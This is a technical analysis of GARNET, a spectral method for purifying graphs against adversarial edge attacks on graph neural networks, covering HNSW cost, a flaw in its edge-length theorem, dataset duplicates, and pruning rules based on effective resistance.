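Building an exact kNN graph requires computing the distance between every pair of nodes. The largest graph in the GARNET experiments, ogbn-products, has 2.4 million nodes and therefore about three trillion pairs, each with 500 coordinates to compare. GARNET instead uses HNSW, an approximate method that Malkov and Yashunin (2016) introduced in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*.

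HNSW builds an index, a separate graph used only to find neighbours. The index has several layers. The bottom layer contains every point, and each layer above contains a random sample of the one below, so the layers shrink exponentially. A search starts at the top and keeps moving to the linked point closest to the query. When no linked point is closer, it drops one layer and continues from there. Links are longer in the upper layers, which lets the search cross the data quickly. In the bottom layer, the search keeps a list of the best candidates found so far, so that one dead end does not stop it.

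The index grows one point at a time, and the same search finds candidates for each new point to link to. The new point links to a candidate only if that candidate is closer to the new point than to any point the new point already links to. This spreads the links in different directions. Malkov and Yashunin found that linking only to the nearest points caused searches on clustered data to get stuck at cluster boundaries. A spectral embedding tends to group points into clusters, so GARNET depends on this rule.

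Malkov and Yashunin derive a search time of $O(\log n)$, which gives $O(n\log n)$ for a whole kNN graph. Deng and colleagues adopt that figure and put the total cost of purification at

$$O\big(r(|E|+k|V|)+|V|\log|V|\big),$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of nodes and edges. The last term leaves out the cost of each distance, which grows with the number of coordinates $r$.

The logarithmic scaling is also uncertain. Its derivation assumes that each layer is an exact Delaunay graph, on which greedy search always finds the nearest point, and that the graph's average degree stays bounded. HNSW only approximates such a graph. Simulations with four-dimensional data supported the logarithmic scaling, but the degree of a Delaunay graph grows exponentially with dimension. Malkov and Yashunin leave open the high-dimensional case, which includes the 50 or 500 dimensions that GARNET uses.

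Later theory does not support a general guarantee of speed. Indyk and Xu (2023), in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, constructed data on which HNSW needs time proportional to $n$ to answer a single query with reasonable accuracy. Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues (2026), in *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search*, proved that no method of this kind can guarantee less than linear time on every dataset, however rough an approximation it may return. Their proof uses mutually perpendicular points of increasing length, which the search visits in the same order whatever the query. This construction needs as many dimensions as points, so it does not describe GARNET's embeddings. For about $\log n$ dimensions they prove a weaker bound, close to $\sqrt n$, and only for searches that stop at the first step without progress.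 It is therefore reasonable to expect GARNET to run in near-linear time on ordinary data, but there is no proof that it will.

Memory is less of a concern. Deng and colleagues allow $O(|V|\log|V|)$ for the index, but Malkov and Yashunin show that it uses a constant amount of memory per point on average, typically 60 to 450 bytes. For ogbn-products, the index would take about 1.1 gigabytes at the top of that range, while the 500 coordinates per node take almost 5 gigabytes in single precision.

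### A sparse stand-in for the low-rank matrix

Deng and colleagues also present the kNN graph as a less computationally demanding substitute for the dense matrix of truncated SVD. Keeping only the $k$ largest entries in each row would make that matrix sparse, but would require computing the whole matrix first. Under the condition on eigenvalues given earlier, the matrix equals $VV^\top$, so its entries are inner products of rows of $V$, and one can search for the large ones by running a nearest-neighbour search on $V$, without forming the matrix.

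The two selections are related but not identical, because

$$\|V_i-V_j\|^2=\|V_i\|^2+\|V_j\|^2-2\,V_i\cdot V_j.$$

A small distance means a large inner product only if the rows have similar lengths. The rows of $V$ often have different lengths because the eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian include a factor of $\sqrt{d_i}$, the square root of node $i$'s degree.

Selecting by large entries of $VV^\top$ and selecting by distance can give very different graphs. In a star, for example, one hub has edges to nine leaves. With $r=1$, the hub's coordinate is 0.71 and each leaf's is 0.24. In $VV^\top$, the entry for a leaf and the hub is 0.17 and the entry for two leaves is 0.06, so keeping large entries keeps the true edges. But the leaves all lie at the same point, 0.47 from the hub, so for any $k$ up to 8, each leaf's $k$ nearest neighbours are other leaves. The only true edges come from the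 hub's own $k$ neighbours, so with $k=3$ the ordinary kNN graph contains three of the nine.

### The bound on edge lengths

The main argument for nearest neighbours is GARNET's Theorem 3.3. It says that if $\lambda_r\le1$, then

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\|V_i-V_j\|^2\le0.25\,r.$$

Deng and colleagues interpret this to mean that nodes joined by an edge in the clean graph lie close together in its embedding, so a nearest-neighbour search will find them. The proof splits the sum by eigenvector into terms of the form $(1-\lambda_k)\sum_{(i,j)\in E}(v_k(i)-v_k(j))^2$ and sets the inner sum equal to $v_k^\top L_{\text{norm}}v_k$, which is $\lambda_k$. Each term is then $\lambda_k(1-\lambda_k)$, which is at most 1/4, so adding up $r$ terms gives the bound.

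The error is in the inner sum, which belongs to the ordinary Laplacian. For the normalised one, von Luxburg gives the identity

$$ v^\top L_{\text{norm}}v=\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\left(\frac{v_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{v_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right)^2.$$

If every node has the same degree $d$, the inner sum is $d$ times this expression, so the proof's value is too small by that factor. With unequal degrees there is no fixed factor, and the theorem itself can fail. In the star with $r=1$, the only eigenvalue used is 0, so the proof's formula gives 0 and the theorem's bound is 0.25, but the true sum is $9\times0.47^2=2.0$. For a star with $n$ leaves, the true sum is $(\sqrt n-1)^2/2$, which grows without limit, so a larger constant would not fix the theorem. The theorem happens to hold for the clean six-node graph with $r=2$, where the true sum is 0.41 and the bound is 0.5.

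The repair is to divide each node's row by the root of its degree. Writing $W_i=V_i/\sqrt{d_i}$, the identity for the normalised Laplacian gives

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\|W_i-W_j\|^2=\sum_{k=1}^r(1-\lambda_k)\lambda_k\le0.25\,r,$$

and the rest of the proof goes through. Apart from the weights, the columns of $W$ are the eigenvectors of another normalised Laplacian, $I-D^{-1}A$. Von Luxburg recommends these for clustering because the extra degree factor can produce artefacts.

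One such artefact can link nodes to neighbours in the wrong cluster. Suppose a graph consists of two disconnected clusters with equal total degree, and $V$ contains the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0. Up to a common scale, a node of degree $d$ then lies at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin, along one axis for the first cluster and along a perpendicular axis for the second. A node of degree 1 is $3-1=2$ units from a node of degree 9 in its own cluster, but only $\sqrt2\approx1.4$ units from a node of degree 1 in the other. Once it runs out of nearby low-degree nodes in its own cluster, it will link to the other one. $W$ avoids this because all the nodes of a cluster coincide. Scaling every row of $V$ to length 1 would have the same effect and make distances agree with inner products, though von Luxburg cautions that this magnifies the noise in very small rows.

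### What an eigenvalue says about distance

Even the repaired bound does not imply that edges are short compared with other pairs. On a large graph, all distances in $V$ are small because the squared lengths of the $n$ rows of $V$ add up to at most $r$. It is more useful to compare edges with random pairs of nodes, which can be done exactly for the rescaled coordinates.

Take any eigenvector $v$ of $L_{\text{norm}}$ after the first, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and let $u_i=v_i/\sqrt{d_i}$. The sum of $(u_i-u_j)^2$ over the $m$ edges is $\lambda$, so the mean is $\lambda/m$. Now draw two nodes independently, each with probability $d_i/2m$, which amounts to picking a random end of a random edge. Because $v$ has unit length, $\sum_id_iu_i^2=1$. Because it is perpendicular to the first eigenvector, $\sum_id_iu_i=0$. Under this draw $u$ therefore has mean 0 and variance $1/2m$, and the squared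 difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance, or $1/m$. Hence

$$\frac{\text{mean of }(u_i-u_j)^2\text{ over edges}}{\text{mean of }(u_i-u_j)^2\text{ over random pairs}}=\frac{\lambda/m}{1/m}=\lambda.$$

An eigenvalue of 0.1 means that, along its eigenvector, the mean squared distance across an edge is one tenth of that between random pairs. At 1 the two distances are equal, and above 1 edges are longer. For the whole embedding $W$, the ratio is an average of $\lambda_2,\dots,\lambda_r$ with weights $1-\lambda_k$. This is a sound reason to use eigenvectors with low eigenvalues and to look for edges among near neighbours.

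This still holds only on average. In the attacked six-node graph, the second eigenvalue is 0.42, and the mean squared difference is 0.053 over edges and 0.125 over random pairs. But the bridge c–d and the false edge a–f each have a squared difference of 0.167, more than the average random pair. A kNN graph loses the edges between clusters, whether they are true or false. The closeness required for a link also gets stricter as graphs grow. On Cora with $k=30$, a true neighbour must be among the nearest 1.2 percent of nodes to guarantee a link, and on ogbn-products with $k=50$, among the nearest 0.002 percent.

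### Heterophilous graphs

The identity does not involve class labels. Deng and colleagues argue on similar grounds that GARNET does not need homophily and will return a heterophilous graph when the clean graph is heterophilous. This is true when the edges follow the graph's smooth patterns, regardless of class labels, but not when heterophily is itself the pattern that determines the edges.

*A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Kuznedelev et al., 2023) gives the example of a dating network in which most connections join people of opposite genders. If all of them did, the pattern with +1 for one gender and −1 for the other would have eigenvalue 2, and its mean squared difference across edges would be twice that across random pairs. $V$ leaves this pattern out, so the kNN graph cannot separate the genders and will mix links within and between them. Including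 the pattern would not recover the true edges either, because each node's nearest neighbours would then tend to share its gender, making the rebuilt graph homophilous.

As evidence for their claim, Deng and colleagues compare the share of edges that join nodes of the same class.

| | Cora | PubMed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| GARNET's graph | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

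GARNET preserves most of the homophily in Cora and PubMed and adds some links between classes. The figures for these two datasets are informative because random edges would score far lower. The figures for Chameleon and Squirrel are much less informative. Both datasets have five classes, and if these are about equal in size, random edges would score about 0.20, so a rebuilt graph with no resemblance to the original could have produced nearly the same figures. Platonov and colleagues object to this homophily score in general because it depends on the number of classes and their balance.

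They also found that both datasets contain many duplicate nodes, a defect directly relevant to nearest neighbours. The nodes are Wikipedia articles, with classes based on monthly traffic. In Chameleon, 1,387 of the 2,277 nodes have exactly the same traffic and outgoing links as another node, as do 2,978 of the 5,201 in Squirrel. Duplicates occur in both the training and test data, so a model can classify a test node by recognising its neighbourhood from training. GraphSAGE, a standard GNN, classified 75 percent of Chameleon's duplicates correctly but only 46 percent of the other nodes.

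A spectral embedding makes this leak easy to exploit. The eigenvector equation determines a node's coordinates from its neighbours and its degree, so two nodes with the same neighbours have identical rows in $V$. Unless an attack alters one of these duplicates, the distance between them is zero and the kNN step links them first. One group of duplicates in Chameleon has 92 members, all of the same class, so every node in it can get all 50 of its neighbours from the group.

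GARNET's experiments use the versions with duplicates. On clean Squirrel, GARNET raised the accuracy of GPRGNN, a GNN that can adapt to heterophily, from 39.5 to 43.4 percent. Deng and colleagues attribute such gains to new edges between nodes that are spectrally similar but far apart in the clean graph. Links between duplicates could also explain the gains. These links are probably a minority of the rebuilt graph's edges, since its homophily is low, but a test on the filtered datasets that Platonov and colleagues released would show how much they contribute. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) still bases its main comparison on the original versions and reports the filtered versions separately.

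### Spectral coordinates, features or both

Attacks on edges don't change node features, so they would not affect a kNN graph built from features. Deng and colleagues tested this kind of graph on their two homophilous citation graphs, along with a version that joins the features to the spectral coordinates before the nearest-neighbour search. The table gives a GCN's accuracy in percent, on the clean graph and then after the attack, averaged over ten runs. Nettack changed five edges per target, and Metattack changed 20 percent of all edges.

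| | Cora, Nettack | Cora, Metattack | PubMed, Nettack | PubMed, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed graph | 80.96 / 55.66 | 81.35 / 56.28 | 87.26 / 66.67 | 87.16 / 77.20 |
| Features only | 52.65 / 52.65 | 56.44 / 56.44 | 83.01 / 83.01 | 78.66 / 78.66 |
| Spectral (GARNET) | 81.08 / 67.04 | 79.64 / 73.89 | 87.96 / 86.12 | 85.37 / 85.14 |
| Spectral and features | 83.73 / 64.35 | 81.93 / 71.97 | 88.76 / 86.56 | 86.16 / 84.88 |

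The feature graph's immunity to attack helps little on Cora. It does worse than the attacked graph under Nettack and about the same under Metattack. It also falls short of the 62.1 percent that Jin and colleagues reported for a GCN with no edges at all, so linking papers by their words appears to do harm there. PubMed's features are much more informative, and the feature graph does better than the attacked graph under both attacks. The spectral graph does better than the feature graph in every column.

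Joining the features to the spectral coordinates raises accuracy on the clean graph in all four settings but lowers it under attack in three. On Cora under Nettack, accuracy falls by 19 points from clean to attacked with the joined input and by 14 with spectral coordinates alone. The two accuracies under attack differ by 2.7 points, which could be chance given standard deviations of two to three points. The lower accuracy is still surprising, because the attacker did not change the added features.

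Scaling may be part of the reason. On Cora, the rows of $V$ have an average squared length of at most 0.02, while two papers whose yes-or-no features differ in a single word are a squared distance of 1 apart. Without rescaling, the features would determine almost every neighbour, and the joined version should resemble the features-only one. It clearly does not, so Deng and colleagues presumably used scaled features, although their published algorithm only places the two sets of coordinates side by side. The relative weight of the two sets is another setting to choose. SimP-GCN avoids a joined distance by keeping a feature graph alongside the observed one.

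#### When the attacker also changes features

An attacker who can edit features can do more damage to the joined version than to the spectral version, because the joined version uses features to help choose neighbours. In the spectral version, altered features do not affect which edges the base graph contains. The GNN still mixes in the altered values, but if a node has 30 unaltered neighbours, its own features make up only a small part of its average. In the joined version, an attacker could copy words from another class's papers into the target's features and give it up to $k$ new neighbours from that class, without changing any edge in the original graph.

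Deng and colleagues suggest replacing the feature matrix with a low-rank approximation before joining it to $V$. They reason that attacks on features, like attacks on edges, mostly affect the small singular values, but they give no results for this method. It has the same weakness as truncating the adjacency matrix.

### How much of the clean graph comes back

To test recovery directly, Deng and colleagues attacked Cora and Chameleon with Metattack, changing 20 percent of the edges. They picked five nodes at random and listed all the nodes within two steps of each, once in the clean graph and once in GARNET's graph. Recall is the share of the clean list that appears in GARNET's list, and precision is the share of GARNET's list that appears in the clean one. Recall was 0.94 and precision 0.65 on Cora, while recall was 0.87 and precision 0.59 on Chameleon.

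Five nodes are a very small sample from a graph of 2,485. The measure also compares sets of nodes, not edges, so it can be perfect for two very different graphs. In a star with nine leaves, every node is within two steps of every other, and the same is true if all ten nodes are linked to each other. Recall and precision between these two graphs are both 1, although one has 9 edges and the other 45. High recall on Cora therefore shows that GARNET keeps a node's surroundings together, but it does not show whether 94 percent of the true edges return or how many of the attacker's edges return with them.

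Research on other embeddings suggests that many individual edges are lost. In *DeepWalking Backwards*, Chanpuriya, Musco and colleagues (2021) took low-dimensional embeddings of clean graphs, including Cora, and searched for a graph that would produce nearly the same embedding. They used NetMF, which factorises a matrix of how often nodes occur together on random walks. At low dimensions, the relative error between the original and recovered adjacency matrices was often close to 1. If the two graphs have the same number of edges, an error of 1 means that new edges have replaced half of the original ones. The number of triangles could also differ greatly. However, the recovered graphs preserved communities well, and some separated them more sharply than the originals did.

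GARNET's embedding and NetMF both compress a graph into a few smooth components, so the same trade-off probably applies to GARNET, even though it rebuilds the graph with a kNN search and Chanpuriya and colleagues recovered theirs by optimisation. The trade-off would also explain how GARNET can lose original edges and add new ones and still support an accurate classifier. Chanpuriya and colleagues embedded their recovered graphs, whose edges had fractional weights, and trained a classifier on the result. It performed almost as well as one trained on the original embedding, but accuracy dropped when they first converted the weights into present or absent edges.

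## Pruning the rebuilt graph by spectral embedding distortion

GARNET prunes the base graph using a score that Deng and colleagues derive from a statistical model, but their implementation uses a simpler rule. The choice of rule matters most for edges that join communities.

### A graph as a model of node signals

Suppose every node carries a random number, and the vector $x$ of all $n$ numbers follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The inverse $\Theta=\Sigma^{-1}$, known as the precision matrix, describes direct dependence. Its entry $\Theta_{ij}$ is zero exactly when $x_i$ and $x_j$ are independent once all the other values are known. A graph comes in by restricting the form of this matrix:

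$$\Theta=L+\frac{I}{\sigma^2},\qquad \text{density}\ \propto\ \exp\left(-\tfrac12x^\top\Theta x\right),\qquad x^\top Lx=\sum_{(i,j)\in E}w_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2.$$

Here $L$ is the Laplacian of a graph with edge weights $w_{ij}\ge0$. The off-diagonal entries of $\Theta$ are $-w_{ij}$, so an edge represents a direct dependence between two nodes. Signals that change sharply across heavy edges are improbable. The term $I/\sigma^2$ makes $\Theta$ invertible, which $L$ alone is not because it has an eigenvalue of zero.

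Learning a graph then means finding the $L$ under which some observed signals are most probable. Deng and colleagues use the $r$ columns of the embedding $V$ as the signals. Up to constants, the log-likelihood to maximise is

$$F=\log\det\Theta-\frac1r\,\mathrm{tr}\left(V^\top\Theta V\right).$$

The trace equals $\sum w_{ij}\|V_i-V_j\|^2$ plus a constant, so every edge adds a penalty proportional to its squared length in $V$. The log-determinant rises as edges are added, which keeps this penalty from removing every edge. The usual version of $F$ also penalises the entries of $\Theta$. *SGL* (Feng, 2021), the source of GARNET's derivation, drops the penalty on $\Theta$ because the trace already favours sparse graphs.

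$F$ is only loosely a likelihood here, because the columns of $V$ are eigenvectors, chosen to be smooth and perpendicular to one another, rather than random draws. Deng and colleagues note that $F$ still measures how well two matrices fit when the data are non-Gaussian, which is a weaker justification. The scaling of $V$ also matches the model poorly. With large $\sigma^2$, a pattern with Laplacian eigenvalue $\lambda$ has variance $1/\lambda$, so a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 should have 50 times the variance of one with eigenvalue 0.5. GARNET's squared weights, $|1-\lambda|$, are 0.99 and 0.5 for these patterns, a ratio of about 2.

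### From the gradient to the score

Let $e_{ij}$ be the vector with 1 at node $i$, −1 at node $j$ and 0 elsewhere. Then $V^\top e_{ij}=V_i-V_j$, and raising the weight of edge $(i,j)$ by $\delta w$ adds $\delta w\,e_{ij}e_{ij}^\top$ to the Laplacian. Feng expands the eigenvalue equation, keeps the first-order terms and multiplies by the eigenvector $u_k$, which gives

$$\delta\lambda_k=\delta w\,(u_k^\top e_{ij})^2.$$

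An edge raises an eigenvalue most when its endpoints have very different values in that eigenvector. Since $\log\det\Theta$ is the sum of $\log(\lambda_k+1/\sigma^2)$, the gradient of $F$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_{ij}}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{(u_k^\top e_{ij})^2}{\lambda_k+1/\sigma^2}-\frac1r\|V^\top e_{ij}\|^2.$$

For large $\sigma^2$ the sum is the effective resistance between $i$ and $j$. GARNET approximates it with the $r$ lowest eigenvectors of the base graph. With $U=\left[u_1/\sqrt{\lambda_1+1/\sigma^2},\dots,u_r/\sqrt{\lambda_r+1/\sigma^2}\right]$, the gradient becomes $\|U^\top e_{ij}\|^2-\frac1r\|V^\top e_{ij}\|^2$. Deng and colleagues turn the difference into a ratio, the spectral embedding distortion:

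$$s_{ij}=\frac{\|U^\top e_{ij}\|^2}{\|V^\top e_{ij}\|^2}.$$

**GARNET prunes the edges with low spectral embedding distortion**, those whose score $s_{ij}$ is below a threshold $\gamma$. A low score means that two nodes are far apart in $V$ although the base graph already connects them by many routes, so their edge adds little to the log-determinant and greatly increases the trace penalty. Edges with high distortion are valuable, despite the name, because they join nodes that are close in $V$ but poorly connected in the base graph.

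The gradient changes sign at $s=1/r$, which is 0.02 for $r=50$. Feng's definition of distortion includes the factor $r$, so under that definition the sign changes at 1.

A gradient describes small changes in weight, but pruning removes the whole edge. The exact effect follows from a standard identity for determinants. If $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance, deleting the edge changes $F$ by

$$\log(1-w_{ij}R_{ij})+\frac{w_{ij}}r\|V^\top e_{ij}\|^2.$$

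For an edge of weight 1 in a triangle, $R=2/3$ and the logarithm is −1.10, while the gradient alone gives −0.67. For a bridge, an edge whose removal splits the graph, $wR$ is exactly 1, so the logarithm is minus infinity, while the gradient gives only −1. Removing a bridge therefore never improves this objective, however long the bridge is, unless $\sigma^2$ is small.

### The rule in GARNET's implementation

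Computing $U$ is slow because it requires eigenvectors of the base graph, which is dense. Deng and colleagues' implementation therefore omits the numerator and removes every edge whose length in $V$ exceeds a cutoff. They argue that the lowest eigenvectors of a dense graph vary only slightly from node to node, so the numerator is similar for all edges and the denominator determines the ranking. They found that the simpler rule did not reduce accuracy.

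They cite von Luxburg's tutorial for the argument, but its results suggest qualifying it. The lowest eigenvectors are nearly constant within a cluster but change sharply between clusters, so the numerator should be much larger for edges between clusters than for edges within them. In the clean six-node graph, the second eigenvector contributes 0.09 to the numerator for edge a–c and 0.62 for the bridge c–d.

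*Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading* (von Luxburg, Radl and Hein, 2010) gives better support for the simplification. It proves that in large kNN graphs the effective resistance between two nodes approaches $1/d_i+1/d_j$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their degrees. Almost all the resistance arises where the current leaves one node and enters the other, because it can take many routes in between. In simulations, about 1,000 nodes were often enough for a close match. If degrees are also similar, the numerator is nearly constant. The result fails when a strong bottleneck separates the two nodes, which is again the case when a bridge joins them.

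It also concerns the full resistance, of which GARNET's $U$ contains very little. In an unweighted graph, the squared differences of $u_k$ over all edges add up to $\lambda_k$. After division by $\lambda_k$, each eigenvector except the first contributes exactly 1 to the sum of the numerators, so all the eigenvectors together contribute $n-1$ and the lowest $r$ contribute $r-1$. On Cora that is 49 out of 2,484, or 2 percent. The discarded 98 percent must include most of the part that depends only on degree, and what $U$ retains is the part that changes sharply between clusters. Dropping the numerator may therefore bring GARNET closer to the score with exact resistances than computing the truncated version would.

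If the numerator is a constant $c$, the gradient is negative when $\|V_i-V_j\|^2>rc$, so the likelihood does lead to a cutoff on length, but one too high to prune much. Two nodes with 50 neighbours each in the base graph have a resistance of about 0.04, which puts the cutoff at a squared distance of $50\times0.04=2$. No two rows of $V$ can have a larger squared distance, and the average for random pairs on Cora is at most about 0.04. With exact resistances and edge weights of 1, maximising $F$ would therefore raise nearly every weight and prune almost nothing. The likelihood supports removing longer edges before shorter ones within a cluster, but the stopping point has to be found by experiment.

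The $\varepsilon$-neighbourhood graph, listed in von Luxburg's tutorial, joins all pairs of nodes closer than a distance $\varepsilon$. GARNET's implementation keeps only the edges that belong to both this graph and the kNN graph. The distance cutoff is useful when a node has fewer than $k$ similar nodes. In an isolated group of ten nodes with $k=30$, each node has to take at least 21 neighbours from outside the group, and the cutoff can remove them. It can also leave an outlying node with no neighbours.

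### Weights of one over distance

Three of GARNET's four authors also worked on a later method that uses the same objective. Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *SAGMAN*, a framework for measuring how stable a GNN's outputs are, build a kNN graph from spectral coordinates and give each edge the weight $w_{ij}=1/\|X_i-X_j\|^2$, where $X_i$ is the embedding of node $i$. Their Theorem 3.2 states that pruning edges with a small ratio

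$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\|X_i-X_j\|^2}=w_{ij}R_{ij}$$

maximises $F$ and is equivalent to spectral sparsification. The ratio has the same form as GARNET's, except that the resistance now comes from a weighted graph, in which a long edge conducts poorly.

Spectral sparsification means finding a graph with few edges whose Laplacian $L'$ satisfies $x^\top L'x\approx x^\top Lx$ for every $x$. Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava solved the problem in *Graph Sparsification by Effective Resistances* (2008) by drawing edges at random. Each draw picks an edge with probability $w_{ij}R_{ij}/(n-1)$, and about $n\log n$ draws are enough, according to the summary in *Constant Arboricity Spectral Sparsifiers* (2018). The sampled edges get new weights to compensate for those never drawn.

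The product $wR$ is the edge's leverage score. *Determinant-Preserving Sparsification of SDDM Matrices* (2017) describes it as the share of the graph's spanning trees, counted by weight, that contain the edge. (A spanning tree connects all the nodes without forming a loop.) Every spanning tree contains every bridge, so a bridge scores 1. *Spectral Hypergraph Sparsifiers of Nearly Linear Size* (2021) states that no edge scores above 1, that only bridges score exactly 1, and that the scores add up to $n-1$.

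The clean six-node graph illustrates the effect of the weights. Suppose the base graph is the clean graph and $V$ contains only the second eigenvector, scaled as in GARNET. Nodes a and b then have the same coordinate, as do e and f, so the scores for these two pairs are defined only as limits.

| Edge | Squared length in $V$ | Resistance, all weights 1 | Score, all weights 1 | Score, weights 1/distance |
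|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–b, e–f | 0 | 0.67 | unlimited | 1 |
| a–c, b–c, d–e, d–f | 0.012 | 0.67 | 55 | 0.5 |
| c–d | 0.330 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 |

With all weights equal to 1, the bridge c–d has by far the lowest score, because its resistance is only 1.5 times that of a triangle edge, while its squared length is 27 times as large. It is also the longest edge, so the ratio and the simple cutoff both remove it first, which splits the graph. GARNET's published algorithm gives no weights for the base graph, so this column is the closest to its rule.

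With weights of 1/distance, the bridge c–d has the maximum score and is safe from pruning. Its length no longer lowers its score, because a longer edge also has a higher resistance. The score now depends on whether there is another route between the edge's endpoints, and there is none between c and d. The four short edges that connect c and d to their triangles have the lowest scores.

These four edges also show that scoring all edges once and pruning them together can disconnect the graph. Both a–c and b–c score 0.5 because each provides an alternative if the other is removed. If a defender removes a–c and recomputes the scores, b–c becomes a bridge and its score rises to 1. But a single pass with a threshold of 0.6 removes all four edges, leaving the pairs a–b, c–d and e–f disconnected from one another.

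The equivalence in Theorem 3.2 is therefore looser than its wording suggests. Random sampling with new weights has a guarantee that deleting every edge below a threshold lacks. Cheng and colleagues' actual procedure avoids the worst of this problem by grouping nodes into clusters of limited resistance, thinning each cluster with a spanning tree and keeping edges between clusters. Feng adds edges instead of pruning them, starting from a spanning tree of a small kNN graph, adding the edges with the largest gradients and recomputing the eigenvectors after each round. This took about 40 rounds on a mesh of 10,000 nodes, whereas GARNET makes one pass.

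### Attackers' edges between communities

The two rules treat edges between communities in opposite ways, and attackers add many such edges. In a homophilous graph, a rule that removes long edges first will remove many of the attacker's edges if the kNN step has recreated them. It will also remove true bridges such as c–d, but this may reduce accuracy only slightly when classes coincide with communities.

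A rule that protects bridges can also protect the attacker's edges. If the attacker adds a–f to the six-node graph and the base graph is the observed one, a–f and c–d get equal scores under either weighting. With all weights equal to 1, they share the lowest score, so pruning removes both first. With weights of 1/distance, they each score 0.5 because each provides an alternative to the other. The edges a–b, b–c, d–e and e–f also score 0.5, so the score doesn't distinguish the false edge from these true edges inside the triangles.

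Whether a false edge survives pruning depends on how many other edges link the same two groups. If $q$ edges of equal length link two tightly knit groups, each scores about $1/q$. One false edge among twenty true ones scores about 0.05 and is a candidate for pruning, while a false edge that is the only link to a small group scores 1. The weighted rule is thus most likely to keep false edges where few edges link two groups, which is also where a single edge disturbs the spectral embedding most.

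Cheng and colleagues deliberately add bridge-like edges, which they regard as "spectrally critical", to the original graph. They report that this makes GNNs more stable against evasion attacks. GARNET's cutoff removes the same kind of edge to defend against poisoning. The aims differ, so the two policies don't strictly contradict each other, but they can't both follow from maximising $F$, which would mean keeping these edges.

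Neither rule helps much once the attack has moved the coordinates. If false edges pull two nodes close together in $V$, the kNN step joins them with an edge too short for the cutoff to remove. Pruning mainly removes false links between nodes that are still far apart, which the kNN step added because it found no closer neighbours.

### What pruning adds, and where to set the threshold

Deng and colleagues report that pruning improves accuracy by about 2 points. Purification as a whole raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora by almost 18 points when Metattack had changed 20 percent of the edges, so most of GARNET's benefit must come from rebuilding the graph. *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that combines a neighbour graph built from features with a corrected version of the observed graph. The neighbour graph provided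 most of the robustness, and the correction mainly added stability when edges were missing. However, those experiments used noisy and missing edges, and the method's second step differs from GARNET's pruning.

A badly chosen threshold $\gamma$ can lower accuracy by more than pruning raises it. Deng and colleagues tried values of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 under Nettack with one changed edge per target, and the wrong choice lowered accuracy by up to 3 points. Values around 0.01 did reasonably well on all the datasets tested, and the recommended range is 0.005 to 0.05. GPRGNN was less sensitive to the threshold than a GCN, which Deng and colleagues attribute to its ability to adapt its filter to the pruned graph. One changed edge is a mild attack, so the best threshold under five changes, or under Metattack, could differ.

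The recommended range includes $1/r=0.02$, the point at which the approximate gradient changes sign, but this is weak support for the theory because the settings in an early version of the paper vary far more. A defender could not have reused one graph's value for another. The settings are 0.05 for Cora and PubMed, 0.003 for Chameleon and Squirrel, and 0.00003 for the two large graphs, where $r$ was 200 and $1/r$ is 0.005.

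Deng and colleagues chose their settings under weak attacks and kept them for stronger ones. This avoids tuning separately for each attack strength but still assumes the defender knows which attack to expect. In practice, the defender also has no clean graph to tune on.

The defender could instead choose the threshold by accuracy on held-out labelled nodes. This is unreliable against Nettack, because a threshold that suits the untouched nodes may prune too little to protect the few targets. Held-out accuracy should be more informative against Metattack. The defender could also simulate an attack on the observed graph and choose the threshold that works best against it, but the choice would then depend on how closely the simulation resembles the real attack.

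A defender could also fix the number of edges instead of the threshold. An attack that changes 20 percent of Cora's edges leaves the total between about 4,055 and 6,083, so the observed count is a fair estimate of the clean one. Pruning the base graph to the observed count would require neither labels nor a guess about the attacker. But this would discard more than four fifths of the 37,275 candidate edges, and the choice between protecting bridges and removing them first would then affect the result far more than under light pruning.

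## Pruning the observed graph by how a trained network distorts distances

GARNET scores edges using eigenvectors alone. Wang's pruning method also uses a trained GNN, and deletes observed edges whose endpoints lie far apart in the GNN's hidden layer. *SPADE* introduced this score to measure the robustness of image classifiers.

### Distance mapping distortion

Suppose a model turns each input into an output. Let $X$ be a graph that links similar inputs and $Y$ a graph that links similar outputs, with one node per data point in both. For two nodes $p$ and $q$, *SPADE* defines the distance mapping distortion as

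$$\gamma(p,q)=\frac{d_Y(p,q)}{d_X(p,q)}=\frac{e_{pq}^\top L_Y^+e_{pq}}{e_{pq}^\top L_X^+e_{pq}}.$$

The distances are effective resistances, and the vector $e_{pq}$ is 1 at $p$, −1 at $q$ and 0 elsewhere. The pseudoinverse $L^+$ inverts a Laplacian on every eigenvector except those with eigenvalue zero. A large distortion means that the model maps two similar inputs to very different outputs, so a small change to the input could change the output a lot.

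Finding the largest distortion by checking every pair is slow on a big dataset. *SPADE* bounds it with the largest eigenvalue of $L_Y^+L_X$:

$$\gamma_{\max}\ \le\ \lambda_{\max}(L_Y^+L_X)=\max_{v\perp\mathbf 1}\frac{v^\top L_Xv}{v^\top L_Yv}.$$

The bound holds because the vectors $e_{pq}$ are a small subset of the vectors whose entries sum to zero. Maximising the ratio in the definition over all such vectors therefore gives a value at least as large, and that value is the eigenvalue.

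The right-hand side compares how rough a pattern is on the two graphs. The top eigenvector is the pattern that is roughest on $X$ relative to $Y$. For a pattern that is 1 on a set of nodes $S$ and 0 elsewhere, the ratio is the number of edges leaving $S$ in $X$ divided by the number leaving it in $Y$. The top eigenvalue is therefore large whenever many edges of $X$ cross a boundary that few edges of $Y$ cross.

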